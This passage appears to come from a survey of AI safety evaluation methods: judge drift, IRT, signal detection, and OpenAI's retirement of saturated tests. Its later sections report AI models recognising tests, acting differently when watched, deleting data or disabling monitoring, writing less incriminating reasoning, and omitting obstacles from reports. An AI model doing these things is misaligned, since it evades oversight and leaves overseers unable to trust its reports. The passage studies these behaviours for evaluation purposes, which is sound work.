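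On problems not seen in training, all nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer answers than on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead improved accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on older answers changed little, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. For example, the largest judge, trained on older answers with a combination of two methods, scored 71.4% on older answers and 65.2% on newer ones. The version trained on newer answers scored 71.1% on newer answers and 68.5% on older ones.

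The same three models without any judge training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer answers, which suggests that part of the initial drop came from those pairs being harder to judge, not from the judges' age. The gain from retraining is better evidence of ageing, because it compares two judges on the same pairs.

Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers takes fewer resources than replacing it. Singh and colleagues report that this closes most of the gap for two of the three models, but their published accuracies are less encouraging. On newer answers to unseen problems, continued training gained 3.3, 0.7 and 0.0 points for the three models, while training a new judge from scratch with the same method gained 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3.

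New questions can be as much of a problem for a trained grader as new models. The largest judge, trained on newer answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to problems in its training set but only 71.1% on unseen problems. A developer who replaces prompts that no longer tell models apart but keeps the same trained grader may therefore make the grader less accurate, and should add anchors for the new prompts before grading answers to them.

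The ageing effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where the drop on newer answers was at most 1.8 points. All of these judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and none labelled replies for safety. The study is therefore a good reason to test a safety classifier on each new generation of models, but it doesn't show when one will need replacing.

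### How much human labelling a judge can save

Testing a grader on every new model takes human labels, and a developer might hope that a stronger judge would reduce the number needed. The usual method is a correction such as PPI++, tested by Fiedler, which needs human labels on only a small random sample.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the saving. They measure it by a factor, τ. If 1,000 human labels combined with a judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,500 human labels alone, τ is 1.5. For yes/no labels, no unbiased method can do better than:

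τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels on the replies of the model under test. Dorner and colleagues then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5, and τ therefore at most 2, whenever:

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ model's score

If the judge is right no more often than the model it judges, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited verdicts.

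A judge can agree with people often while providing almost no information. If a model's replies are safe 98% of the time, a judge that calls every reply safe will agree with people 98% of the time and miss every unsafe one. Dorner and colleagues show that for any level of agreement that is at least 50% but below 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no labels.

The condition usually holds on a mathematics test when the judge is no better at mathematics than the model under test. It can hold on a refusal test even for a very capable judge, because the model's score is so high. For a model that is 99% safe, the judge avoids the limit only if it agrees with people more than 99% of the time. The table applies the formula to the grader from the previous section's worked example, which has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

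| Model's true unsafe rate | Grader's agreement with true labels | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 92.7% | 2,040 |
| 4% | 95.9% | 1,470 |
| 1% | 96.7% | 1,140 |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 1,015 |

In the first row, the grader's accuracy is higher than the model's safety rate, so the limit of two doesn't apply. In the last row, the grader saves almost nothing, although its agreement with the true labels is the highest in the table.

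In practice the savings were often well below the limit. When Dorner and colleagues evaluated judges on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, τ stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat, but τ was still below 2 when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

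The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model under test. If it makes only a fraction ε as many, τ can be as high as 2/ε. For a model that fails on 2% of prompts, a tenfold saving would require a judge that mislabels no more than 0.4% of replies. This is most realistic when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is enough labelled data to train a specialised grader. Giving the judge information that makes errors easy to see, such as the database responses in Ghafouri's study, could also help. Sampling separately from different kinds of prompt can help too, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely took the saving past a factor of two for frontier models.

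The limit also assumes that the developer has to make a new estimate of the grader's bias for each model. Reusing an old estimate would save labels, but the result would be wrong if the grader's errors differed between models, as they did in Fiedler's experiments. The same mathematics applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers, so cheap human labels don't avoid the problem.

### When the grader's own model changes

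General-purpose judges need no special training, but developers regularly replace the model behind them with a newer one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests whether scores mean the same thing after such a change. Pairs of older and newer judges from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families scored 348 machine-learning research proposals, using the same instructions. The proposals came from the SoundnessBench dataset, which is based on conference submissions and includes reviewers' scores and verified flaws.

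They describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

In this formula, z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is the judge's general leniency or strictness, and g converts the total into the reported score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response. The triggers below come from Zhang and Yang's proposed audit, which checks for the failures in this order.

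| Failure | What changes | Trigger in the audit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | g flattens, so different proposals get the same score | More than half the anchors get one score, or good and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new judge |
| Order | w changes, so some proposals swap places | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
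| Origin | b changes, so all scores move up or down | Accept/reject decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors | Adjust the scores, using the anchors |

Each of the three upgrades mainly showed a different failure. In the next table, a positive shift means the new judge was stricter. Separation is the distance between the average scores of good and flawed anchors, in standard deviations.

| Upgrade | Shift in average score | Separation, old to new | Tied pairs, new judge |
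|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% |

The new Qwen judge was more lenient throughout, which mainly moved the zero point of its scale. Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but this hid a change of order. The new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and adding or subtracting a constant can't correct that.

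The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score. Its written reasons still referred to the details of each proposal, so a developer who read a few of them would have seen nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in good ones, so the failure was in turning that assessment into a score. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the variation in scores, but they still varied at least 42% less than the old version's.

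If a safety grader failed like this, every tested model would start getting nearly the same average score on the day of the upgrade, even if the models and prompts had not changed.

The proposed audit takes about 200 calls to the judges. The developer uses each version of the judge to score a few dozen anchors several times, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The repeats are necessary because a judge can give the same item different scores on different runs. For example, switching to the new Mistral judge changed 59% of the top 30% of proposals, but two runs of the old version also differed by 38%. In tests on smaller subsets, about 24 anchors were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis for a working judge, provided the developer deliberately included both good and flawed ones. With eight anchors picked at random, the separation check was impossible 62% of the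 time because the sample had no good anchors or no flawed ones.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than v4-flash, so a newer or stronger judge is not reliably harsher. In both cases they found no loss of resolution and recommended adjusting the scores. For the GPT pair, they checked this advice on 220 more proposals. The audit had correctly found a problem but greatly understated its size, since the two versions disagreed on 33% of accept/reject decisions on these proposals, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement from 33% to 19%.

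The ranking check needs more work, because applied literally it would flag all three of the original upgrades and the GPT pair as changes of order, including the two that Zhang and Yang treat as suitable for a simple adjustment. A developer who depends on rankings should rescore when the check flags a change. If the developer only needs a pass mark, adjusting the scores may be enough.

The main limitation for safety work is that the judges scored research proposals, not safety transcripts, and the results did not carry over fully even to Python code. When the same judges reviewed 48 short pieces of code, half with planted bugs, the new Mistral version was much more lenient than the old one but did not collapse. Its most common score made up only 31% of the results, and it separated good code from bad almost as well as the old version had. Developers therefore have to take the anchors from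 the kind of test they will use the grader on.

A grader that gives only safe/unsafe labels would also need different triggers. One of its two labels always covers at least half the anchors, so the check for a single dominant score is useless. Paired discrimination on planted faults is a better check, because it falls to zero if the grader labels everything safe.

The developer should keep the old grader and the stored replies for at least one release after an upgrade. If scores for the same replies bunch together under the new grader but not under the old one, the upgrade caused the bunching. Labelled anchors can then show which grader is more accurate.

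## What can still be learned once scores have converged

A pass/fail score leaves out most of the information in a reply. Two models can solve the same task in very different ways, or have the same average score but fail on different prompts. So a developer who has checked the grader and still sees bunched scores may be able to learn more from the replies they already have before paying for a new test.

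### Asking the judge to compare

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other research groups, tested whether language-model judges could estimate a model's ability from tasks it had solved.

The researchers grouped past models by half-year and used each group to make predictions about the next. Their main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They measured each target's ability on the remaining, harder items, which the judges never saw. The judges read only successful transcripts, from up to 100 saturated items per domain. Each transcript included the answer and any visible reasoning and tool use.

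Since every transcript was correct, pass/fail scores couldn't separate the targets. The score-only baseline therefore gave each target the average ability of the earlier models. The table shows the average squared error of each method's predictions.

| Method | How it works | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Uses scores alone | 1.37 |
| Absolute scoring | A judge rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
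| Embeddings | A program turns each transcript into a list of numbers | 1.01 |
| Text features | A program measures length, hedging, tool calls and so on | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | A judge picks which of two transcripts came from the more capable model | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the baseline's error 5.3-fold and was the only method to do significantly better than the baseline overall. The judge compared a target's transcript with an earlier model's transcript for the same task, in both orders. It also compared the earlier models with one another. The researchers knew those models' abilities, so they could work out how often the judge preferred the stronger model for a given difference in ability. They used that relationship to turn a target's win rate into an estimate of its ability.

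One physics question shows how scoring answers separately differs from comparing them directly. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, used a standard result to answer, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 also derived that result. Kimi K2 Thinking, acting as judge, scored both answers 6 out of 10, but when it compared them directly, it chose GLM-5.2's whichever answer came first. The judge missed a slip in GLM-5.2's derivation, so it was apparently rewarding the answer for including a derivation, whether or not the derivation was correct.

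Identical pass/fail scores therefore don't prove that a language-model judge can't tell the models apart. Here the same judge produced a tie on one question and a consistent preference on another. Changing the question takes less work than replacing the judge, so it is worth trying first.

The evidence is weaker for models of the same generation, which are usually the ones a developer wants to separate. The judges never compared two targets directly, and much of the baseline's error arose because newer models were better on average. The study's published ability estimates allow a rough check. For coding in early 2026, giving all eight targets their true average ability would have produced an error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging, so the judges' result could come entirely from recognising that the new generation was stronger. For late 2025, it would have produced an error of about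 0.62, compared with 0.17 for pairwise judging. The judges clearly separated those models, which differed a lot.

### Where pairwise judging fails

The researchers also tried the method on earlier models in mathematics and science. It failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods they tested across both subjects. The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three conventional ones. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37. A developer who relied on this method could badly underestimate a new kind of model.

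The advantage also shrinks on tests that are more fully saturated. In the main analysis, weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" items. When the researchers kept only items that every model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In science it reached 1.18 times, which is worse than using no transcripts. The researchers note that science tasks often produce short transcripts. Refusals are often shorter still, so a judge can learn little from comparing two of them.

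Outside testers face another obstacle, because companies often withhold their models' reasoning. Removing it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 per half-year, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring, because the judge had to compare each target with every earlier model. About $6 of comparisons was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity. Spending more did not always help, since extra comparisons can't remove the judge's consistent bias.

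The study measured capability, not safety, so it doesn't show that a judge can tell which of two models is safer when both give safe replies. The judge might prefer the longer or more apologetic refusal. A developer who wanted to try this would need older models with known failure rates on harder prompts, to check whether the judge's preferences predict those rates.

### How item response theory weighs prompts

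An ordinary score counts every prompt equally. Item response theory, which the transcript study used to measure ability, jointly estimates a trait for each model and the difficulty and discrimination of each item. The usual version for safety tests is:

P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's trait, how safely it tends to respond. The difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of replying safely. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises with θ around b.

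Take two invented prompts, a blunt request for bomb-making instructions and the same request hidden in a story:

| Prompt | a | b | Safe replies at θ = 0 | Safe replies at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 1 | −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Request in a story | 2 | 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The two models perform almost identically on the blunt request but very differently on the story. An item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), so for a model at θ = 1, the story is about 150 times as informative as the blunt request. A test of mostly blunt requests can therefore give similar scores to very different models.

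The weighting can also produce strange results. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on different items. Suppose one model refuses only the blunt request and another refuses only the story. Both score 50%, but if traits follow a standard normal distribution, their estimates are about −0.2 and 0.5. Because the story has the higher discrimination, the second model gets the better safety rating even though it gives bomb-making instructions to anyone who asks plainly.

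### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 models. They first dropped 188 prompts that had no valid responses or on which every model got the same result. That is under 4% of the total, but the models ranged from about a billion parameters to about a trillion, so a prompt stayed in even if only the weakest models failed it. Among five frontier models, many more prompts would probably give the same result for every model and so be useless for telling them apart.

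Three factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while a single factor explained only 47%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors but aren't certain whether there is a third.

Models with similar average scores can still differ on individual benchmarks, because those differences can cancel out in the average. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two were closely correlated (0.89). Both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A strict model gains on the first two benchmarks and loses on the third, so its average can match a lenient model's. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such trade-off,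 so its strength seems to depend on the models and prompts.

Even models with matching abilities gave different replies. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so close that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks, yet these pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts. Some of that is noise, because a model's results also change when it answers the same prompts again, at a typical rate of 2.8% on one benchmark and 25% on another.

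The method can also greatly reduce the number of prompts needed for testing. For several benchmarks, about ten prompts, or 1 to 3% of the questions, were enough to approximate the full score if a program chose each one according to the model's earlier replies. Three fixed tests of 25 prompts each recovered the three factors using less than 2% of the whole suite. These short tests are useful for checking a model repeatedly during training, but they are too imprecise to separate models whose scores are close together. The short truthfulness test, for example, predicted scores on the benchmark TruthfulQA with a typical error of about five percentage points.

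Unlikely patterns of replies can reveal that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, a check for improbable patterns caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest harm category. It caught 35% of runs in which the model was always cautious, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the always-cautious runs. All these models were following an instruction, and a model trained to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

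### Spreading out scores near the ceiling

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, ICML 2026) appears to offer a direct solution to saturation. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Yet the models' estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart on that scale.

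Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Those two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a difference already obvious from the raw results. The new scale also exaggerates tiny differences near the ceiling. If all the prompts were alike and had a discrimination of 1, going from two failures in 1,000 to one would raise θ by 0.7, as much as going from 40 failures to 20, even though the first change could easily be luck. Across the six benchmarks in the study, the trait estimates ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97.

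Anyone using these estimates to separate models near the ceiling therefore needs to know the estimates' standard errors. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to one recent version of the method and notes that earlier work on that version reported only point estimates.

The evidence for using fewer prompts is more convincing. Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the smallest number of prompts that would produce a model ranking with a correlation of at least 0.90 to the full benchmark's. On AIR-Bench, choosing prompts to suit each model cut the number from 5,694 to six. The method cut the number by at least 80% on every benchmark where it reached that correlation. But random selection worked about as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it needed fewer prompts to reach 0.90. Each check ranked ten held-out models, and a correlation of 0.90 across ten varied models can still leave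 the top few in the wrong order.

### Too few models, too much alike

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams taken by thousands of people, but AI benchmarks usually have many more questions than models, and the models often fall into clusters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated combinations of conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Comparing a handful of nearly equal frontier models is difficult for both of these reasons.

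Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same weakness in real data. They chose the 25 most discriminating prompts using half of their models, then re-estimated the prompts' discrimination using the other half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. A developer who decided which prompts to retire using a fit without these assumptions could therefore keep many that only looked useful by chance.

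The common version of the theory also assumes that one trait explains all the results. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this for HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, using 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Three of the leaderboard's four datasets of harmful requests were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, still varied enough to analyse. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate trait for each kind of request predicted held-out results better than any model with one trait. Copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it.

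The mixture can distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single overall trait, the two groups still differed significantly on 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately within each kind of request, only one such prompt remained. This result is a good reason to report a separate score for each kind of request, which a developer can do with any number of models and no statistical fitting. The drop doesn't prove that the mixture caused the original differences, because matching on narrower traits can also absorb real differences between the companies.

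Deciding whether a score measures what it is named for takes more than statistics, however many traits the statistical model includes. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, argues that it also takes subject expertise, theory and other evidence.

### Separating caution from judgement

A model can improve its score on harmful requests by recognising them better or by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones that it refuses:

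d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × ( z(H) + z(F) )

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2.05. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily. For three invented models:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
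| Model A | 98% | 2% | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Model B | 98% | 20% | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Model C | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |

B refuses more harmful and harmless requests than C does, but it is no better at telling them apart. A test with only harmful requests would still rate A and B as equal and put C behind them.

The same calculation separates Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two of the small models that almost never gave harmful help in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests. If all their other replies to harmful requests count as refusals, d′ is about 5.4 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama. Llama's is lower because it refused far more harmless prompts.

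*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to test 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a fallback for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. So if a new release scores higher on a refusal test after its developer has rewritten the system prompt, the model may only have become more cautious. Testing it on harmless requests as well would show whether it has.

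The study is much less useful for ranking frontier models. The d′ was 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested these three on only 28 to 30 requests each. Just eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were harmful.

The labels are another weakness. The automated judge agreed with a human rater on 68.6% of 105 replies from the frontier models, and most of the disagreements involved replies that offered safe help instead of a flat refusal. The calculation counts safe help as a failure to refuse, so a model that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative appears to have missed the danger. A developer using d′ for safety should count such replies as correct.

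Splitting the score also stops helping once a model makes no mistakes of either kind. A share of 100% has no finite z value, so analysts apply a small correction, which makes the result depend on the number of prompts. With the correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth used, a perfect model gets a d′ of about 4.5 on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and about 6.0 on 400 of each. To compare such models, the developer needs requests closer to the line between harmful and harmless.

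## What developers and regulators do when a safety test saturates

Since August 2025, OpenAI has dropped, replaced or announced plans to retire at least 11 safety tests. Models scored nearly perfectly on some. Others had an unreliable grader, a leaked hint or an answer key OpenAI no longer trusted.

| Test | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal set | Announced its retirement, August 2025 | Recent models were close to perfect |
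| Jailbreak test based on StrongReject (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | Replaced it, March 2026 | A harder test was available |
| Anti-Scheming and Memory (whether a monitor can spot problems in a model's reasoning) | Dropped both until repaired, April 2026 | The grading was unreliable |
| Two prompt-injection tests (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Retired both, September 2026 | Saturated |
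| Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench (hacking) | Retired both, September 2026 | Saturated |
| VulnLMP (hacking) | Retired it, September 2026 | Other tests and expert assessments took its place |
| Protein binding | Retired it, September 2026 | A file setting gave away part of the answer |
| DNA design | Retired it, September 2026 | Another model's predictions served as the answer key |

OpenAI explained these decisions in words. It gave no score, gap between models or number of releases at which a test has to go.

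### How OpenAI replaced its refusal test

The standard refusal set had stopped distinguishing between models by December 2024. In the safety report for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) compared four models on that set and on a harder one it had written to measure further progress.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, safe replies | 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
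| Harder set, safe replies | 71.3% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Standard set, harmless requests answered | 91% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

These figures suggest that easy prompts, not a bad grader, caused the bunching. OpenAI used an automated grader and the same measure, "not_unsafe", for both sets. The grader flagged about 1% of GPT-4o's replies on the standard set and 28.7% on the harder one, so it could recognise many unsafe replies. It flagged so few replies on the standard set that its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 1%. We can't tell from the scores how many unsafe replies it missed.

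The harder set separated GPT-4o from the o1 models by about 20 points, but the three o1 models were still within 1.4 points of each other.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4o and o1 on requests that combined text and images. GPT-4o replied safely to 99% of the harmful ones and o1 to 96%. But GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless ones, compared with 96% for o1. A developer who retired the whole test because both safety scores were near 100% would lose its most informative result, the gap on harmless requests.

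In August 2025, the GPT-5 system card described the standard safety test set as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing it and share the harder Production Benchmarks instead. Both sets cover several languages, but the new one is mostly long, multi-turn conversations based on real use.

OpenAI scored both sets of prompts with language-model graders and the same "not_unsafe" metric. It did not say whether the grading model or the wording of its policy had changed since the o1 report, so scores are hard to compare across the two reports. Within the GPT-5 card, the harder prompts are the most likely reason for any difference between the two sets.

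On the new prompts, gpt-5-main was significantly better than GPT-4o on two categories of illicit requests and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Three other declines were small enough to be noise. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation failures and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity.

In the same card, OpenAI published a check of a different grader, the one it uses for factuality. People agreed with this grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to be better than people at finding errors. The card's discussion of refusal tests includes no such comparison, so outside readers can't estimate how much grader error narrows the gaps between models.

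By 2026, the Production Benchmarks again produced many near-ties. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking generally performed on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking but improved significantly on non-violent illicit activity and self-harm. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. By then OpenAI had renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and was checking the model's actions as well as its replies.

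For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model says. OpenAI grades every reply in these tests and reports the share that comply with the policy, whereas in its standard tests it grades only the final reply. A conversation with nine safe replies followed by an unsafe one would fail a standard test but score 90% on a new one, so the two scores aren't comparable even if the grader is the same. Each model's replies also change the conversation, so a developer can compare models on the same scenarios but not on identical prompts.

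### Choosing prompts that older models failed

The way OpenAI chose prompts for the Production Benchmarks favours new models over the ones whose failures supplied the prompts.

Suppose an old and a new model both give unsafe replies in 2% of ordinary conversations. The developer builds a test from conversations that the old model failed. The old model fails 60% of them when it tries them again, while the new model, which has different weak spots, fails only 30%. The new model appears safer, although the two are equally safe overall, because the test leaves out the conversations that only the new model would fail.

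In one of its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. It acknowledges that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on those prompts are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This helps check whether Astra merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair.

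A second jailbreak test reduces this bias by letting the attacker adapt to each model during the conversation. OpenAI introduced this kind of test with GPT-5.4, replacing one based on StrongReject. The earlier test inserted known jailbreaks into requests from OpenAI's refusal set. By the release of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking was scoring at least 99.5% in all four of that test's categories, and o3 at least 98.5%.

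The newer test also counts failures more strictly, because a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n of an attacker's attempts. This can separate models that rarely fail on a single attempt, but a grader's false alarms also add up across attempts.

OpenAI also keeps old attacks as a regression check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

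### Using ordinary conversations as a regression check

To estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, OpenAI tried a second kind of Production Benchmark with GPT-5.4. It took conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically.

OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of about 466 per million. The company uses these estimates mainly to look for regressions. In earlier research, the method could predict whether a model's failures would increase by a very large amount, even though the way people use the models changes and real conversations are hard to recreate.

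Smaller changes are hard to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it takes about 50,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that failure rate. The grader must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged 466 in every million safe replies, a model that never broke the policy would get the same score.

OpenAI did a similar check on Astra with 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. A monitor looked for severe misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On this many tasks, that difference is statistically significant whether or not the two models failed on the same ones, even though their scores would look tied at 99.94% and 99.87%.

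The monitor may still have missed a larger share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. OpenAI identified misaligned actions by judging the models' written reasoning, and its other tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information. To explain the whole difference between the models, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's severe actions as to Sol's. OpenAI's results don't establish a gap that large in these tasks, but the true improvement could be smaller than the 53% it reported. Human reviewers would need to check unflagged attempts from both models to settle the question.

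### When models recognise the test

Models that recognise a test can get similar scores without behaving similarly in ordinary use. In the simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is some evidence that test recognition does not explain the difference, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

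OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Summarising the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't establish that, but if a new model recognises more tests than the old one did, similar scores are weaker evidence that the two behave alike.

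The two new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, a difference that an overall impression of "about the same" would have hidden.

### When the grader is the problem

OpenAI's clearest case of dropping tests because of their grading followed an apparent decline in performance rather than a tie between models. The two tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, measured whether a monitor could detect problems by reading a model's reasoning. A separate grader judged the model's answer, and OpenAI counted the monitor as right when its verdict matched the grader's. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 on both tests.

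OpenAI's staff then read the cases where the monitor and the answer grader disagreed. The Memory test gave the model a hint, and the model's reasoning often mentioned and apparently used it. The monitor flagged this, but the answer grader detected no effect on the final answer, so the test counted the warning as a false alarm. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for generally suspicious behaviour, while the answer grader checked for one particular failure. Much of the apparent decline probably came from these mismatches, although OpenAI could not rule out a real decline. It decided to leave both tests out of future cards until it had better versions.

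A retirement decision needs this kind of evidence. The score prompted an investigation, but the decision depended on people reading the cases where the monitor and the grader disagreed.

OpenAI also retired an automated grader while scores were low. In one biology test, models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins. Predictive models called BPNet scored these designs against designs from a freely available program. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7%, far below OpenAI's 90% threshold. But nobody had tested the designs in a laboratory, and OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model had improved at biology or learned to reproduce BPNet's mistakes.

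The two scores on this test were close, but the problem was that BPNet graded the answers. New prompts would not have changed that. A developer who retired tests only because scores were close would have retired this one for the wrong reason. OpenAI is replacing it with tests that use unpublished laboratory measurements.

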